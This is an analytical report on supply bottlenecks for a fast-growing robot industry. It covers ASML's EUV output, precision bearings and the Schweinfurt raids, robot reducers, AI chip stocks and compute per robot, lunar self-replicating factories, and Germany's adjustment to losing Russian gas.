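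In July, Dassen described the 30% planned for 2027 as a balance between what customers were asking for and what ASML was asking of itself and its suppliers. He said ASML would see what else it could do if customers wanted considerably more. The 30% is therefore mostly a forecast of demand. But ASML was also building somewhat ahead of firm orders, since it studied the figure of 110 machines for 2028 before customers had ordered that many.

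ASML also has more to lose from building too much than from building too little, because it pays for empty buildings itself. When it builds too little, chip makers and their customers lose most of the income from the missing chips, and ASML can usually sell the machine later. Khaleej Times reports that ASML now asks for large down payments, which Dassen called "enough to hurt" a customer who cancels, and that it is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 while it assesses customers' readiness and its own ability to supply them. Down payments shift some of the risk to chip makers and should make it easier for ASML to build early.

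But in October, ASML acknowledged that demand for 2027 exceeded its plans and said it was studying extra capacity for 2028. It apparently can't add much to the coming year's output even with the orders in hand, and the dozen extra machines for 2028 would add only 11% to its plan. Output up to about 2028 therefore seems close to a physical limit, although that limit depends on what ASML and its suppliers decided to build in earlier years. If ASML had begun the Eindhoven campus in September 2023 and built it on the same schedule, the first phase would have opened in 2026.

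Some chip makers may not be short of machines. TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. If new machines were delivered before cleanrooms were ready for them, fabs would limit chip output, and faster growth at ASML would do little to raise it.

The output figures don't yet show whether ASML can grow in proportion to its size. Low-NA output rose by 21 machines in 2026, and the planned increases are about 20 in 2027 and 25 in 2028. Steady growth of 30% a year and a fixed increase in output of about 25 machines each year fit these numbers almost equally well, but by 2035 ASML would make about 690 machines a year in the first case and about 285 in the second. Binder's argument that a sector can make up for long lead times by building in parallel works only in the first case.

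If ASML and Zeiss start several large sites before the first Eindhoven phase opens, that would be good evidence of proportional growth. Building one site at a time would point to fixed additions. It would also help to know how long Zeiss takes to get from ordering a new measuring chamber to the first mirror that passes, and whether that time shortens with each chamber.

The most direct way to test whether caution is slowing ASML and Zeiss would be for a government or a group of chip makers to guarantee purchases for ten years, so that the two companies no longer risked paying for empty plants. If both then moved their opening dates forward and ordered more equipment, caution had been holding them back. If they kept the same dates, the delay would come from building the plants, calibrating the instruments and training the staff.

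## Are precision bearings a bottleneck of the same kind?

Almost every machine with a turning shaft needs bearings, and the best bearings are accurate to a small fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre. But many companies make them, engineers have several ways to do without them, and a good workshop can achieve that precision with less precise tools, so they are much less likely than EUV mirrors to hold back a growing industry. Production of humanoid robots would probably run short of precision gears before bearings, and factories could increase gear output faster than ASML is expanding.

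A bearing holds a moving part in position while letting it turn. In a rolling bearing, steel balls or rollers sit between two rings, one fixed to the shaft and the other to the machine's frame. Because they roll instead of sliding, friction is a thousandth or two of the load, compared with about a tenth for greased metal sliding on metal. The Swedish engineer Sven Wingquist invented a version in 1907 that keeps working when the shaft bends, according to Sharing Sweden's *Self-aligning ball bearings*. He then founded SKF, which is still one of the largest bearing makers.

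### How makers reach the precision

International standards sort bearings into tolerance classes called Normal, 6, 5, 4 and 2, from least to most precise. In a bearing for a 40-millimetre shaft, the inner ring may wobble by up to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in the Normal class and 2.5 in class 2. Normal bearings are good enough for washing machines and conveyor belts. The spindle of a machine tool usually needs class 4 or better, because its wobble causes errors in every part the machine cuts.

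Makers cut the rings from a hard chromium steel, heat-treat them, grind them and polish the track with a fine stone. To make the balls, a press squeezes slugs of wire roughly round. The balls are hardened, then rolled for hours between two heavy grooved plates with a fine abrasive. The largest balls carry most of the pressure and wear fastest, so the batch converges on one size. They also keep turning in new directions, which wears down their high spots. The balls in a good batch are round to within 0.08 micrometres.

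*The U.S. Ball and Roller Bearing Industry Since World War II*, a Commerce Department study by Tucker, put the world bearing market at $23.4 billion in 1999, with about 80% going to the ten largest makers. The best-known makers of high-precision bearings include SKF, Schaeffler of Germany, NSK and NTN of Japan, and specialists such as GMN of Germany. Since 1999, Chinese firms have become large producers, mainly of ordinary grades.

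### The raids on Schweinfurt

In June 1943 the British and American air forces made Germany's aircraft factories their top bombing priority and added its ball-bearing industry as a second, related target. Bearings went into weapons from submarines to tank tracks, and fighter planes depended on them especially, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids*. Plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings. The planners assumed the strict form of the bottleneck claim, in which weapons need bearings in fixed proportions and nothing can replace them. In a 2020 book, Brian Vlaun argues that competition among intelligence organisations for influence over commanders also played a part, according to Air University's review *Selling Schweinfurt*.

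The fullest early account of the results is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), by a team the US government sent to study German records and question German officials. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and 36 were lost. In September the town's plants made 35% as many bearings as before the raid. If plants elsewhere kept working normally, Germany lost about a third of its bearing output.

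On 14 October, 228 bombers returned to Schweinfurt. German defences destroyed 62 and damaged another 138. The Americans could not sustain such losses, so they stopped sending bombers that far without fighter escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

As Gilbert recounts in *The Air Offensive Against Germany*, Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, called an emergency meeting the morning after the October raid and demanded to know why the industry hadn't already dispersed. Officials reminded him that he had promised to protect it. The government then did several things at once:

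- It put one official in charge of recovery, with unlimited priority for workers and materials.
- It moved production to scattered sites. Most of the machine tools had survived, even where the buildings around them hadn't.
- It drew on large stocks of finished bearings.
- Designers switched equipment to other types of bearing wherever they could.

Imports helped less. *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?* (Golson, 2011) estimates that direct exports from Sweden made up only about 10% of Germany's bearing supply. Swedish companies supplied far more through their factories inside Germany, and a later version of the paper puts their total share at about 58%. However, those factories were exposed to the same bombs.

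By the autumn of 1944, bearing output had returned to its pre-raid level despite further attacks. The Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the campaign had "any measurable effect on essential war production."

### Olson's explanation, and the historians' doubts

The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation in a 1962 article, which Mark Harrison summarises on VoxEU. Olson argued that much of Germany's supply of ball bearings went into uses where plain bearings, in which the shaft slides in a sleeve, would have worked as well. When ball bearings ran short, manufacturers switched those uses to plain bearings and kept ball bearings for the machines that needed them. Meanwhile the government moved workers and equipment from less important industries to rebuild the bearing plants. Olson criticised Leontief's input-output method for ruling out such adjustments in advance. In a later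 book on food shortages, he wrote that the type of use determines whether something is a necessity or a luxury.

The production figures fit his account. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, reproduces an index of German arms output that stood at 100 in early 1942, a little over 230 in mid-1943 and more than 300 by the summer of 1944. Arms output grew by around 30% in a year when German factories were making no more bearings than before the raids. Stocks covered part of the gap, and arms makers were probably also using fewer bearings per weapon.

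Some historians think the Survey understated the damage. Scattered factories needed more transport and larger stocks, and Phillips O'Brien, whom Harrison cites, reports German estimates that dispersal reduced the potential output of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. Gilbert describes a severe shortage of supervisors and inspectors at the new sites. These problems mostly affected the aircraft industry, though, and only some of its dispersal was a response to Schweinfurt.

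Arms output also stopped growing between mid-1943 and early 1944, the period of the two big raids. Adam Tooze blames this mainly on the British bombing of the Ruhr, which began in March, months before the first attack on Schweinfurt. Harrison points out that separating these effects would take a model of the whole German war economy, which nobody has built. The Survey's finding of "no evidence" therefore doesn't show that the Schweinfurt raids had no effect.

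The raids may also have failed because the Allies didn't repeat them often enough. Bearings received about half of one per cent of all the bombs dropped on Germany. A contributor to the forum thread *Daylight strategic bombing German ball bearings* recalls from the memoirs of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that Speer was puzzled when the attacks stopped in April 1944, though this account is second-hand. Repeated attacks did work against synthetic oil. Bombers returned to the oil plants each time they restarted, 22 times for the largest, and monthly output fell from 310,000 tons to 17,000 by September 1944. Oil plants were also too large and complex to break up and scatter. Olson gave oil as an example of the limits of substitution.

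The Schweinfurt raids are good evidence that an industry can get through a temporary loss of bearings. They are weaker evidence about growth, because giving up inessential uses helps only once. Suppose half of all precision bearings are used where plain bearings would do. Replacing them doubles the supply for everything else, but if bearing output stayed constant, an industry that doubled every year would use up the gain in one year. Germany also kept its machine tools and trained workers, so it was repairing an industry rather than building a new one.

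### What can replace a rolling bearing

Engineers have more alternatives today than German designers had in 1943.

| Type | What holds up the shaft | What it costs in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A sleeve, with a film of oil that the turning shaft drags in | High friction and wear at starting and at low speed; less exact positioning |
| Hydrostatic | Oil that a pump forces into pockets around the shaft | A pump, filters and cooling; heat at high speed |
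| Air | A film of compressed air a few micrometres thick | Low load capacity; needs very clean air and accurate surfaces |
| Magnetic | Electromagnets, with sensors and a controller that keep the shaft centred | High price; backup bearings in case the power fails |

Plain bearings already carry the crankshafts of most car engines. Hydrostatic and air bearings can position a shaft more accurately than rolling bearings, so machine-tool builders use them in some of the most precise grinders and lathes. Magnetic bearings need no oil and hardly wear, but their controllers need chips, so an industry short of both bearings and chips would gain little from them.

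Robot joints are harder to convert. They turn slowly, stop often and reverse, so a plain bearing can't maintain its oil film, and pumps or compressors would add weight to every limb. An automated industry could still reserve rolling bearings for robots and use other types in heavy stationary machines.

Bearing makers can also substitute a different steel, but the bearings may be less reliable. *The Economics of Neutrality in World War II* (Naked Capitalism, 2019) reports that when Britain and Germany made bearings from domestic steel instead of Swedish, the bearings failed much more often, and the failures grounded many British planes when the air force badly needed them. A rolling bearing presses enormous loads onto tiny patches of metal, and cracks start at impurities just under the surface. A newcomer might therefore find it harder to make steel with few impurities than to shape it accurately.

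### Precision from cruder tools

Machinists have long had methods that produce a more accurate surface than any of the tools involved. So although a machine tool usually copies some of its own errors into the parts it makes, building an accurate machine doesn't require a more accurate one.

The classic example is the three-plate method, which the English engineer Joseph Whitworth made famous around 1840. A machinist coats one iron plate with dye, rubs it against another, scrapes away the high spots where the dye transfers, and repeats until the two touch everywhere. The two plates could still match without being flat if one were slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, so the machinist adds a third plate and matches all three in pairs.

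Let a, b and c be the heights of the three plates above a perfect plane at a given point. If plates A and B fit together, a bump on one must sit in an equal hollow on the other, so a + b = 0. The other two pairs give b + c = 0 and c + a = 0. The only solution is a = b = c = 0, so all three are flat. The machinist also rotates the plates by a quarter-turn, because otherwise plates with a slight twist, like a propeller blade, can match one another. The machinist can then use a flat plate as a reference to make straight guides, and a lathe or grinder with straight guides makes better parts than the one before it.

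A machinist can remove a measuring instrument's own error in a similar way. Suppose a gauge checks the roundness of a ring on a rotating spindle. At each angle it reads p + s, where p is the error of the ring and s the error of the spindle. The machinist then turns both the ring and the gauge half a turn relative to the spindle and measures again. The spindle's error now has the opposite sign, so the reading is p − s. The average of the two readings is p, the ring's error, even if the spindle's error is larger. This works as long as the spindle wobbles the same way each time.

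Lapping balls relies on averaging too, and so do hydrostatic and air bearings. Their fluid film spreads the load over a wide area, so small bumps cancel out and the shaft turns more accurately than the surfaces around it were made. A machine shop with iron, abrasives and time can therefore regain high precision without buying anything from a sole supplier. Making precision bearings cheaply and in large numbers also takes grinding lines, furnaces and good steel.

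A bearing plant needs very little of its own product to expand. A grinder that finishes a ring every ten seconds makes about 2.9 million rings in 8,000 hours of work, and it might contain only a few dozen bearings. By the reasoning of the earlier sections, the number of bearing plants could grow as fast as the rest of industry could build them.

### Gears and screws for humanoid robots

Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each robot component with the number a humanoid needs. Factories make tens of billions of bearings a year, so even ten million humanoids with 100 bearings each would use only a few per cent of them. But that total includes every grade, so a shortage of the thin, precise bearings in robot joints wouldn't show up in it.

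The scarcest parts are reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer lowers the speed to increase the force. In a strain-wave gear, the most compact kind, an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the teeth on the outside of the cup into the teeth of a rigid outer ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the motor moves the joint by two teeth, so the joint turns 100 times more slowly than the motor.

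Robots also need planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers between the screw and its nut spread the load over many points of contact, so a small screw can drive a heavy leg. Makers must grind the threads on the screw, rollers and nut to match one another.

| Part | Established makers include | Humanoids a year that present output could supply |
|---|---|---|
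| Planetary reducers | Wittenstein (Germany), Nidec (Japan) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Nabtesco and Sumitomo (Japan) | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave gears | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | 1,000,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Rollvis (Switzerland), Schaeffler (Germany) | 1,500,000 |

These ceilings assume that every part goes to humanoids and none to factory robots or other machines, so the real ones are lower. They also depend on the robot's design. The assumed robot uses 12 strain-wave gears and ten larger reducers, and more dexterous hands could triple that total. If all the extra reducers were strain-wave gears, present output of those gears, which Denain and Rivière estimate at about 12 million a year, would supply only about 210,000 robots. But warehouse work doesn't need such hands, and better software has let robots do precise jobs with simple grippers.

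Under current expansion plans, reducer output should at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. A fourfold rise between April 2026, when the study came out, and the end of 2030 means doubling about every 2.3 years, only slightly faster than ASML plans to expand. The two researchers think a sudden surge in demand for robots could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Over the same period, that would mean doubling every 11 to 17 months.

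They consider making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, if such a surge began at the end of 2027. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and say that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The upper figures therefore depend on a demand shock and rapid growth in reducer plants.

Denain and Rivière also use past production surges, such as that of American fighters in the Second World War, to estimate how fast robot production could grow. These surges typically multiplied an industry's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, so an industry growing 1.2-fold a year might grow 1.7- to 2.6-fold. For established products, such as robot arms and drones, this gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months. Humanoids are too new for this comparison to be very informative.

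Production of reducers can expand this quickly because they need accuracy in micrometres and no cleanrooms. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting lower profits than their Japanese rivals. According to McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*, many humanoid parts are similar to those in electric cars, which gives China's suppliers a head start. But McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most critical parts are still in the early stages of large-scale production, so a 30-fold increase would require many companies to expand at once.

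The estimates assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion. It would take less time if robots helped build the factories and make the reducers, but only after the first large batches of robots were at work.

### How bearings compare with EUV mirrors

The Soviet Union offers a rough guide to how long a country needs to build a bearing industry. According to a declassified CIA report, the country built its first bearing factories during the first Five-Year Plan (1928 to 1932). By the late 1940s, eight factories met most of its needs. Soviet planners had foreign technical help and were catching up with a known technology.

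| | Rolling bearings | EUV mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Ten firms with about 80% of sales in 1999, and many smaller ones | One, Zeiss SMT |
| Accuracy of shape | About 80 nanometres for a very good ball | About 0.05 nanometres |
| Substitutes | Plain, hydrostatic, air and magnetic bearings | None in an EUV machine; DUV machines can print coarser layers |
| Time to start an industry | Under five years for the first Soviet factories | About two decades for Zeiss, from early research to volume production |

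The times aren't strictly comparable, because Zeiss had to invent its methods while the Soviet Union could copy existing ones. A company copying Zeiss might need much less than two decades. It wouldn't need a perfect mirror to start from, because optical workshops already use a version of the three-plate method, measuring three flat mirrors against one another in pairs. It would still have to build the measuring chambers, ion-beam machines and coating equipment, and learn to use them at an accuracy more than a thousand times finer than a bearing maker needs.

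## How many chips would a growing robot industry need?

If demand surged, gear makers might be able to supply enough gears for 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. The number of chips those robots would need depends mainly on how much computing power a robot needs to do a person's job. If it needs about as much as a common estimate for the human brain, the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 could run roughly 100 million robots. If it needs 100 times more, the same chips could run only about a million.

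### Chips for the body and chips for the mind

Most of a robot's chips are controllers, power chips that switch the current, and sensors that measure position, force and light. Xiao counts 1,000 to 2,000 chips in each humanoid, so ten million robots a year would need 10 to 20 billion. That is 1 to 2% of the roughly one trillion chips sold each year, counting single transistors and diodes. Fabs make most robot chips with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, at nodes of 28 nanometres or older.

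The share would rise quickly, though. After six more doublings, to 640 million robots a year, robots alone would use about as many chips as the whole world makes now. Total wafer capacity is growing by 5 to 6% a year, which would delay the shortage by about six months.

A robot also needs memory, which is already in short supply. If each robot carries 64 gigabytes, about as much as eight phones, ten million robots would use about as much memory as 80 million phones. People buy more than a billion phones a year. Memory makers use EUV to print a few layers of their newest chips, but use only DUV for older chips and flash storage.

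The AI that controls the robot runs on an accelerator, either inside the body or in a data centre. Chip makers use EUV for all the leading accelerators, but TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's top accelerator until 2022, at a 7-nanometre node with DUV alone. In its sales data, Epoch AI counts an A100 as a little under a third of its successor, the H100. An industry without EUV could therefore still make accelerators, but it would need about three times as many, and nearly twice the electricity, to do the same work.

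### How much computing a worker needs

Engineers measure an accelerator's speed in FLOP/s, the number of simple calculations it can do each second. One petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) calculations a second.

One method in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) counts the signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, and a computer might need 1 to 100 calculations to imitate each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵, or one petaFLOP/s, was more likely than not to be enough. His estimate covers only the hardware, and software less efficient than the brain would need more.

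Binder bases his computing costs on the one-petaFLOP/s figure. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a computer that runs nonstop needs an average of 0.23 petaFLOP/s for each worker it replaces. By Binder's figures, a server with eight H100s delivers about 30 petaFLOP/s and could replace 130 workers. Ten million H100s could then replace about 160 million workers, roughly the number in the United States. If replacing each worker took 100 times more computing, the top of Carlsmith's range, the same chips could replace 1.6 million.

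These numbers are probably about double what they should be. Thirty petaFLOP/s is close to the peak speed Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, and most AI models don't allow this. Without the skipping, an H100 reaches about two petaFLOP/s and could replace about nine workers instead of 16. A robot that works around the clock and needs one petaFLOP/s would use about half an H100.

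Current robot-control models use less than that. *GR00T N1* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a model for humanoids with 2.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model takes 64 milliseconds to compute the next 16 small movements on one L40, a chip with well under half the speed of an H100. At 120 movements a second, those 16 last 133 milliseconds, so the chip is in use about half the time and the robot needs less than a quarter of an H100.

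These robots can't yet do most factory jobs, so a full replacement for a worker will probably need more computing. The computing per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model 100 times larger than Nvidia's, running just as often, would need up to about 17 H100s for each robot, some 35 times the central estimate. But designers can reduce this by running the large model less often and using a small one to control movement. In Helix, which the American robot maker Figure announced in 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters processes the scene seven to nine times a second, and one with 80 million controls the movements 200 times a second. A very large model could run even less often, and could plan for many robots at once.

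### The stock of AI chips

The usual unit for counting AI chips is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second by the figure for the H100, not counting any speedup from skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure, 17.1 million.

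The total tripled during 2025, so buyers added about 13 million that year. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the 2.5-fold pace, buyers would add 33 million in 2026 and bring the total to a little over 50 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026, and that rate would give about the same total.

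If one H100 can do the work of about nine people, the present stock of 50 million could replace about 440 million workers. Replacing all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take about 400 million H100s, or three doublings of the present stock. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, 50 million H100s could replace only about 4.4 million.

Computing capacity is growing much faster than the 14% a year that SEMI forecasts for leading-edge wafer capacity, because chip makers are giving AI a larger share of their advanced wafers and each new generation of accelerators gets more computing from each wafer. Once AI's share reaches its limit of 100%, capacity can grow only as fast as wafer output and chip design allow. If wafer output grew by 14% a year and chips improved by 30%, Epoch AI's estimate for the yearly gain in computing per dollar, new capacity would grow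 by about 48% a year, which is less than doubling.

Money may run short sooner. Epoch AI expects yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, and thinks recent growth could continue for long only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites a forecast of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. Its figure of 20 million chips "today" appears to be the count for the end of 2025. Growth from 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 200 million two years later would be a doubling every year, as fast as the robot industry grows in Binder's and Forethought's estimates.

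Peak speed also understates recent progress in running models. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, by Epoch AI's estimate, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. This measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as calculations. In a test on one large model, though, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the estimated speed. The measure also assumes that the model keeps a very long text in memory, which suits an AI doing engineering work better than a robot arm that must react to a new camera image many times a second.

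### Who already uses the chips

A robot industry would have to share these chips with other users. The central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for five leading AI developers at the end of 2025, or 40–50% of the chips then running. OpenAI, the largest user, split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Companies outside these five use the remaining chips to recommend posts and adverts, make images and run smaller AI models.

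Demand from existing customers is rising too. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. The price of renting an accelerator had risen by about 30% by May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the industry as a whole. If together they have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

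Robot owners could still outbid many of these users. At Binder's rental price of $2.50 an hour, an H100 costs about $22,000 a year, so the half needed to control one robot costs $11,000. That robot would do the work of four people who cost $70,000 each, or $280,000 in all. Leaving out the cost of the body, the owner could pay for nearly 13 H100s per robot, about 25 times the central estimate, before people became cheaper. If robots needed more computing than that, they would be too expensive to replace these workers even if there were plenty of chips, unless computing got cheaper.

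Robot makers would find it harder to outbid AI research for chips, because a developer may value a lead over its rivals more than any wage bill. But research also reduces the number of chips that robots need. If better software halved each robot's computing needs every year, the number of robots could double every year on the same chips.

### How many doublings the chips could support

Suppose an industry starts with one million robots, can get a quarter of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents, and doubles every year. The table gives the number of doublings before chips run short, using the earlier formula for how long a surplus lasts.

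| Computing per robot | H100s per robot | Robots that all 50 million could run | Doublings if the stock stays fixed | Doublings if the stock grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the central estimate | 0.05 | 1 billion | 8.0 | 19 |
| Central estimate (1 petaFLOP/s) | 0.5 | 100 million | 4.6 | 11 |
| 10 times the central estimate | 5 | 10 million | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 times the central estimate | 50 | 1 million | none | none |

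If the stock of chips is fixed, each tenfold rise in the computing power needed per robot reduces the number of times the robot population can double by 3.3. Getting half of the world's chips instead of a quarter allows only one more doubling. The estimate of what a robot needs therefore matters more than how many chips the robots' owners can take from other users. The chips also wear out after several years, so a long expansion would have to replace them.

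A few large companies would have to agree to the diversion. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They rent out much of it, so a robot maker could get a share without buying any chips. But contracts with AI developers already cover a lot of that capacity, and a government that wanted the chips for its own industry might have to break those contracts.

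Once the surplus is gone, every new robot needs newly made chips. At the central estimate of computing per robot, making ten million robots a year would take five million H100-equivalents, or about 2.2 million accelerators with the speed of a TPUv7. If a million accelerators a year require four EUV machines, as calculated earlier, about nine machines could print them all. ASML plans to make about 85 in 2027. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, the same number of robots would require about 870 machines, nearly three times as many as ASML sold from 2018 to 2025.

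### Importing the parts that are hard to make

*Replicating systems concepts*, from a NASA study in the summer of 1980, describes a lunar factory that would start from a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Rockets would land the seed, made up of robots, mining machines and processing equipment, and it would build a copy of itself from lunar soil in about a year. The hardest parts to make, or "vitamins", would come from Earth.

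The group thought the factory could make roughly 90 to 96% of its own mass. The rest would be light things that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Silicon is plentiful in lunar soil, and the vacuum would help with some steps of chip making, but the group expected electronics to come from Earth for a long time.

Measuring closure by mass makes sense for a lunar factory, since the main cost of an import is launching it. Each copy would need 4 to 10 tonnes from Earth instead of 100, and chips would be a tiny part of that. But suppose that each 100-tonne copy contains 10 kilograms of chips and that the number of factories doubles every year, starting from one. In the tenth year, the factories would build 512 copies and need about five tonnes of chips. In the twentieth, they would build about 524,000 and need 5,200 tonnes. Chip makers on Earth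 use around 14,000 tonnes of silicon wafers a year, so the lunar factories would need more than a third of their output. Two years later, they would need 21,000 tonnes, which is more than Earth's chip makers produce. From then on, lunar production could grow no faster than chip production on Earth, even if the factories made everything except the chips, or 99.99% of their own mass.

On Earth, a part's weight is a poor guide to how hard it is to get. The accelerator chips that run a robot weigh a few grams, so a company that made everything else would have a closure of more than 99.9% by mass. Its closure by cost would be much lower. At the central estimate of half an H100 per robot, the chips cost about $12,500. The body costs $30,000 in Binder's model, and the rest of the robot's share of a data centre costs about $14,000. Chips would therefore make up more than a fifth of the robot's cost,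 and well over a third if it needed ten times the computing.

Relative to its chip supplier, an industry on Earth would also start out much larger than the lunar factory would. One million robots at ten times the central estimate would need five million H100s, about a tenth of all the AI chips in the world. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American data centres. Once the robot industry buys most of that company's output, it will have few other buyers left to outbid, and paying more will only help if it gets new fabs built.

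## What happened when industries lost an input they thought essential?

When an industry can't get more of an input by paying more, it has to manage with less or find another way to get what it needs. Germany lost its largest gas supplier in 2022, but its total output barely fell. Carmakers stopped assembly lines in 2021 and again in 2025 because they lacked cheap chips. No customer in China has been able to buy an EUV lithography machine. Chinese firms make some advanced chips without one, at high cost, and the government wants a Chinese-built EUV machine to print working chips by 2028.

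### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought more than half of its gas from Russia, mostly through pipelines. It had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship. Households and factories burned gas for heat, and chemical companies used it as a raw material for products such as ammonia.

The gloomiest forecasts assumed that industry used gas in fixed proportions. Krebs (2022), in *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, considered an embargo starting in May 2022 and calculated its cost in steps:

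- Germany would be short of 290 terawatt-hours (TWh) of gas, 32% of what it used in 2021.
- Power companies could save 105 TWh and buildings 55. Industry would have to save the other 130, or 53% of its usual consumption.
- Six gas-intensive sectors, including chemicals, metals and glass, would have little chance to switch fuels. Their lost production would cost 1.6% of GDP.
- Other factories depend on those sectors, so the total loss of production would be two to five times as large, or 3.2 to 8% of GDP.
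- Lower spending by consumers and firms would cost another 2 to 4%, for a total of 5.2 to 12%.

In a milder scenario with more gas from other countries, the total was 3.2 to 7%. Industry leaders were just as worried. The head of the chemical company BASF asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?"

*What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that stopping all Russian energy imports would cost Germany 0.5 to 3% of GDP, less than the 4.5% fall in the pandemic year of 2020. The estimate depended on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace gas. Gas made up only about 1% of German spending. If the elasticity were 0, losing 20% of the gas would reduce output by 20%, but if it were just 0.05, the loss would be 2.7%.

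The economists accepted that a single plant might be unable to use less gas. But a country can close that plant, import its product and keep the factories that use the product running.

Russia settled the question by cutting the flow of gas through its main pipeline to Germany from June 2022 and stopping it at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), written by two of the nine economists and a colleague, compared German gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 with the average for the same months of 2019 to 2021.

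| Users | Usual gas use (TWh) | After the cutoff (TWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | −26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | −17% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | −2% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | −20% |

The end of Russian supplies removed gas equal to 41% of Germany's usual consumption. Imports from elsewhere, about half of them from Norway, replaced 33 percentage points of this. Most of the extra LNG landed at terminals in neighbouring countries, because Germany's first terminal opened only in mid-December. Together with the savings, the imports were enough to put extra gas into storage. The weather helped little, since the winter was slightly colder than the average of the previous four, and mild temperatures explain less than 13% of the gas saved over 2022 as a whole.

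Much of the gas saving in German industry came from moving production abroad. BASF cut ammonia output at its main German site and made more at its plants in other countries, including the United States, where gas was much cheaper. One glassmaker instead switched its furnaces from gas to fuel oil. Output in the five most energy-intensive sectors, about a sixth of German industry, fell by close to 20%, while output in the rest fell only slightly. If every factory had needed gas in fixed proportion to its output, industrial production would have fallen by about 26%.

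Government policy mattered too. Germany helped households and firms with a payment based on their past gas use instead of capping the price, so anyone who used less gas still saved its full market price. Hassan (2023) argued in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that such policies were essential, because the economists' predictions assume that higher prices can lead users to cut back or switch to substitutes.

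Germany's GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, but it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Krebs and Weber (2024), in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?*, argue that GDP should instead be compared with what it would have been without the energy crisis. In the year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it was 4.1% below the forecast that Germany's main research institutes had made in spring 2022. Real wages fell by 4% in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950, and the cost of net energy imports rose from €70 billion to €137 billion. Krebs and Weber give much of the credit for avoiding a gas shortage to the government, which bought gas almost regardless of price.

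The 4.1% lies between Krebs's main forecast and that of the nine economists, but it isn't a clean test of either because it includes the war's other economic effects, such as those of uncertainty and higher interest rates. Krebs's forecast was also for an embargo from May, whereas Germany kept receiving some Russian gas until August. Moll and his co-authors calculate that Germany could have stopped buying in April and still ended the winter with its storage a quarter full, if consumption had been the same.

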